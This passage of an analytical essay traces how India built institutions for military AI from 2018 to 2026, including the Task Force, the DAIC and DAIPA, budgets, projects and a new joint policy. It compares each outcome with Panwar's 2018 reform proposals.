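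Panwar's 2018 plan did not make anyone responsible for data between projects, and this gap has become more pressing since. Vikramaditya (2026), a naval captain, argues that warfare has already moved from being centred on platforms, such as ships and aircraft, to being centred on data. Even if he overstates the change, an office that manages projects one machine at a time is poorly placed to look after data that many machines will need, so someone would have to own that data between projects.

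## What institutions did India create, and how do they compare with his proposals?

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) set up its Task Force on military AI on 2 February 2018. N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, led its 17 members, who came from government, the Services, universities, established companies and start-ups. He had earlier run Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software company, so he knew the kind of firm that had mostly stayed out of defence.

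The Hans India (2018) reported in May that the project would give the Services unmanned tanks, ships and aircraft, and that the government expected the Task Force's recommendations by June. Panwar wrote his monograph while the Task Force's report was pending. In it he warned against making the DRDO central to whatever followed, which would have repeated the arrangement he blamed for the delay.

The Task Force reported in June 2018. HQ IDS's *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces* (2020) repeats several of the Task Force's recommendations. The Services were to sponsor suitable people for long technical courses, look to private firms and start-ups for new ideas, and consider gradually raising AI's share of their budgets to at least 5 per cent. The recommendations on training and industry were close to what Panwar wanted.

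### The council and the agency

The Ministry of Defence created the Defence AI Council (DAIC) and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) through an order dated 8 February 2019, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force*.

The defence minister chairs the DAIC. Its members include the three Service chiefs, the head of HQ IDS, the ministry's senior civil servants, the head of the DRDO, the national cyber security coordinator, and people from industry and universities. The council is supposed to meet twice a year. It sets the overall direction, gives guidance on data sharing and partnerships with industry, and reviews whether military uses of AI are ethical and safe.

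DAIPA's chairman is the secretary for defence production, a career civil servant. Its members include three representatives of the Services and others from HQ IDS, the DRDO, the state firms, private industry and universities. Despite its name, DAIPA looks more like a committee than an agency, since the order gives it no full-time staff. Its main tasks are to set technical standards, review projects for funding, write policy on intellectual property and contracts, and check that projects finish on time.

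The ministry promised DAIPA 100 crore rupees a year for five years to fund projects, computing facilities, data preparation and training. Each Service was to set aside another 100 crore a year from its own budget. The total of 400 crore a year, about $50 million, was only 3 per cent of what the DRDO alone had spent in 2014–15. It was also far below the Task Force's 5 per cent. India planned to spend roughly 100,000 crore on military equipment in 2019–20, and 5 per cent of that budget alone would have been about 5,000 crore, compared with the 300 crore the Services were to set aside between them.

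DAIPA is very different from the specialist project offices that Panwar wanted inside each Service. Its chairman holds the post because of another job, has many other duties and need not know anything about AI. The chairman answers to the ministry, whereas the head of one of Panwar's offices would have answered to the Service that would use the equipment.

However, the official design handles data better than Panwar's plan, which neglected it. The 2019 order put data sharing on the DAIC's agenda and allowed DAIPA to pay for cleaning and preparing data. India could have combined the two designs, with DAIPA setting common standards and specialist offices running the projects, but the order created only the central bodies.

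Panwar's own opinion of this arrangement is unknown, since his 2022 essay only describes the two bodies.

### What the new system produced

Much of the early work went to state-owned firms. On 1 August 2022 the ministry told Parliament that they had completed 40 of their 70 AI projects, according to India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*. An undated and probably earlier count, in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, suggests that the work was progressing. But these counts give a speech-transcription program the same weight as a robotic vehicle, and don't show whether soldiers use either. DAIPA's actual spending is harder to establish than its allocation.

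In July 2022 the defence minister launched 75 AI products at an exhibition in New Delhi. According to Joshi, they included robotic systems, speech transcription software and an intruder detection system. State firms, private companies, universities and research organisations had collaborated on them. This was wider participation than Panwar had seen in 2018, although the exhibition is better evidence that developers can build such products than that the Services will buy them.

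Indian Defence Industries reported that the Services had also formed an AI sub-committee and a joint working group, adopted a data policy and appointed data management officers. Those officers partly meet the need for someone to look after data between projects. But Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, found that defence and intelligence organisations were still building their AI systems separately, without common standards for exchanging data.

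The DRDO expanded its AI work at the same time. According to OpenGov Asia, it now has three laboratories devoted to AI, including CAIR, and all its laboratories that develop complete systems have formed AI groups. It also helped write the framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI, which its chairman and General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, launched in October 2024. Developers and users are meant to use the framework to judge a system's reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and protection of privacy.

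It is less clear how far the framework had progressed. In a later submission to the United Nations, the Government of India wrote that it was still developing a framework. In October 2026, an Indian delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that India had developed it, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. The accounts may differ because India kept revising the 2024 version. Gowri raises the more serious problem that India's rules for military AI carry no penalties for organisations that ignore them.

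### AI in Operation Sindoor

In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan in Operation Sindoor, and four days of fighting followed. Sareen writes in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* that the Indian military used home-grown AI systems, from autonomous drones to software for predicting supply needs. Ranjan (2026), who argues for self-reliance in military software in *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, counts the Army's Akashteer system among the successes. Akashteer combines reports from many radars into one picture of the sky and helps air-defence units decide which of them should fire.

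Akashteer's performance is the best evidence that Indian military AI had moved beyond exhibitions, but it is hard to assess without knowing how many aircraft and drones the system tracked, how many it missed and how often it raised a false alarm. Radar tracks can also be combined without machine learning, so the performance may be better evidence of India's networking than of its AI. State-owned Bharat Electronics makes Akashteer, so the system's success would not support the private-sector model that Panwar favoured.

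The Army's list of applications grew after the fighting. In December 2025 it published a compendium of 100 digital applications, 60 of them using AI, according to Organiser's *Digitalisation 3.0 and the rise of an AI-ready Indian Army* (2025). They include a small language model called Talwar and a tool for situation reports. The magazine is sympathetic to the government, so its praise for the programme deserves less weight than its count.

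The available account of the Army's 2026–27 roadmap is PWOnlyIAS's *Indian Army AI Roadmap 2026-27*, a study aid for civil-service candidates. It lists translation and speech-to-text tools under trial, and combat drones that the DRDO and private start-ups were still developing. If that is accurate, the language software was closer to use than the combat drones, which is roughly the order that suits a military new to AI.

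### Plans and purchasing rules

The 2025 edition of the Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap (TPCR), the public list of what the Services expect to need over the next 15 years, includes projects with specific uses for AI, according to Gowri. Companies no longer have to guess whether the Services want such systems, as they did when Panwar searched the 2018 edition.

The purchasing rules have changed too. HQ IDS said in its 2020 primer that the timelines of the Defence Procurement Procedure 2016 (DPP 2016) were incompatible with a technology that changes as fast as AI. The Defence Acquisition Procedure replaced DPP 2016 later that year and has a chapter on software-heavy projects. Gowri notes that the chapter, as revised in April 2024, explicitly covers projects whose main product is the output of an AI system. A new Defence Procurement Manual for routine goods and services took effect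 on 1 November 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau.

Panwar's monograph left out Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), a scheme for start-ups. By Ranjan's count, iDEX had led to about 650 contracts by October 2026, across all kinds of defence technology. The scheme also brings universities together with the Services and companies. Panwar's complaint, however, concerned Indian Institutes of Technology contracting directly with the ministry to develop equipment, and it remains unclear whether the main acquisition rules allow this. A professor can join a project by working with a start-up that holds the contract, but would not be in charge of it.

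The Services have lately dealt with AI companies more directly. Kaur (2026) reported in *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub as Startups Hold Talks* that Sarvam, an Indian company that builds language models, was among the start-ups discussing a ₹300-crore defence AI centre with the ministry in April 2026. In October the armed forces signed a memorandum with Sarvam on research, training and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). This is close to Panwar's idea that the Services should work with industry without waiting for the DRDO. But a memorandum is only a statement of intent, and Sarvam still needs orders.

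### The 2026 policy and the "baby steps"

Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal told a public summit in February 2026 that the forces were making every effort to put AI into decision support and surveillance, according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. ThePrint's *AI to play major role in tomorrow's warfare* (2026) reported a more modest assessment from General Chauhan on 7 March, that India was taking "baby steps in AI" and had yet to work out how it wanted to use it.

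Chauhan was answering a question about energy and argued that it was too early to plan power supplies solely for military AI, so he had some reason to play down existing military AI. But he was India's most senior officer and had launched the 2024 framework himself, so he had little reason to invent a weakness. The two officers' remarks are also compatible, because the Services can have dozens of AI programs in use or on trial and still not have decided how AI should change the way they fight.

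Ten days later the Economic Times reported that HQ IDS had drawn up an AI policy for all three Services. *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, 2026) reports that the policy endorses lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms and AI-assisted cyber operations, and calls for close work with industry and universities. The policy also promises "meaningful human oversight".

That phrase could mean that a person must approve every shot, in which case the weapons are not autonomous in the usual sense. It could also mean that an officer only chooses the area and the hours of operation. The weapons would then be autonomous, and some of them might seek out people, which Panwar's 2024 risk scale would forbid.

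In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, Bose, a research intern at Security Risks Asia, reviews an HQ IDS paper that is probably the same policy. Bose praises the paper's attention to data, networks and training but finds few details on timelines, budgets or ways to measure progress. With so few details, a Service could follow the policy for years without anyone being able to show that it had fallen behind.

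### Two outside assessments

In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military* (2023), Lieutenant General D. S. Hooda, a retired Army commander, examined the system four years after it was set up. He called the ministry's steps reasonable but found that the military lacked the plans and structures to make use of them. He proposed an AI directorate at HQ IDS with sections for policy, data and acquisition, and wanted people in AI posts to stay much longer. He thought the 400 crore a year clearly inadequate, since China was spending more than 30 times as much.

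Five years after Panwar's monograph, Hooda, another retired general, supported him on several points and was still asking for specialists, longer postings and purchasing rules suited to AI. But Hooda wanted the new organisation at the joint headquarters, where it could stop the Services from duplicating each other's work, and would have left most purchases to the individual Services. His plan dealt with data better than Panwar's but was weaker on development, because it provided a directorate to approve programmes rather than managers to run them.

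In August 2026, Carnegie India's director, Anit Mukherjee, assessed India's military reforms in *A Halting Turn* (Mukherjee, 2026). He does not discuss AI in particular, but several of his findings bear on Panwar's argument. He thinks the changes since 2019 have been largely positive. The government now encourages private arms makers it once distrusted, and the military has much more freedom to deal with them. The Chief of Defence Staff, a post the government announced six months after it created the DAIC, also heads a new department inside the defence ministry, so senior officers have more say over policy than they had when Panwar wrote.

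Mukherjee also found that start-ups with usable products still face a slow, archaic purchasing system, and that the DRDO, the state firms and the military need to be more open to civilians. He suggests background checks and security clearances so that outsiders can do sensitive work.

### Proposal by proposal

The table compares Panwar's main 2018 proposals with the situation in late 2026. It also includes his criticism of the TPCR because the criticism implied a change he wanted.

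| What Panwar wanted | Outcome | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the public list of future needs | Adopted | The 2025 TPCR includes uses for AI |
| The Services directing military AI research | Partly adopted | HQ IDS writes the policy and each Service was given AI money to set aside, but a civil servant chairs DAIPA |
| A joint doctrine and one for each Service | Partly adopted | The joint policy exists; the state of the separate doctrines is unclear |
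| Better AI training for officers | Partly adopted | The 2019 order told all defence training centres to offer it; the results are unknown |
| Signals leading on AI and the mechanical engineers on robotics | Partly adopted at most | The Army had an AI centre at MCTE by 2021, but neither corps has clear authority over the others |
| University centres with joint funding | Partly adopted | The DRDO has 15 centres with industry and universities, and the military has set up others, by Mukherjee's account |
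| Universities contracting directly | Unknown | iDEX involves them, but their position under the main rules is unclear |
| A two-star specialist running a project office in each Service | Unknown | The 2019 order did not provide for one |
| Managers who stay for the life of a project | Not adopted by 2023; unknown since | Hooda still described rapid turnover |
| Short pilots and early closure of failures | Unknown | The ministry reported completed projects, not cancelled ones |
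| The DRDO's laboratories moving to the Services | Not adopted | CAIR and the newer AI laboratories remain in the DRDO |

India mostly adopted the proposals that added something, such as courses, centres, contracts and a policy. It was slower to adopt those that would have taken power or staff from an existing organisation. For example, Panwar wanted the university centres partly as an alternative to the DRDO, but the DRDO ended up with 15 of them.

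None of this proves that Panwar caused the changes he had asked for. The Task Force finished its report at about the time his monograph came out, so the monograph cannot have influenced it much. Many others were also recommending AI training and closer work with start-ups.

The best evidence that officials read Panwar is the HQ IDS primer, which cites him three times. Two citations are for what the great powers were spending on AI. The third supports an uncontroversial recommendation that Indian manufacturers invest more in research, with government incentives. The primer does not cite him on his plan to move the laboratories or create specialist project offices.

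The primer also recommends placing officers in development teams at every stage, so that the Services and the developers share responsibility for failure. The idea is very close to Panwar's thinking, but HQ IDS credits it to speeches by General Bipin Rawat, then the Army chief, and Ajit Doval, the national security adviser, at a DRDO conference in October 2019. Rawat became the first Chief of Defence Staff less than three months later, which put him in a much better position than a retired officer to see it carried out.
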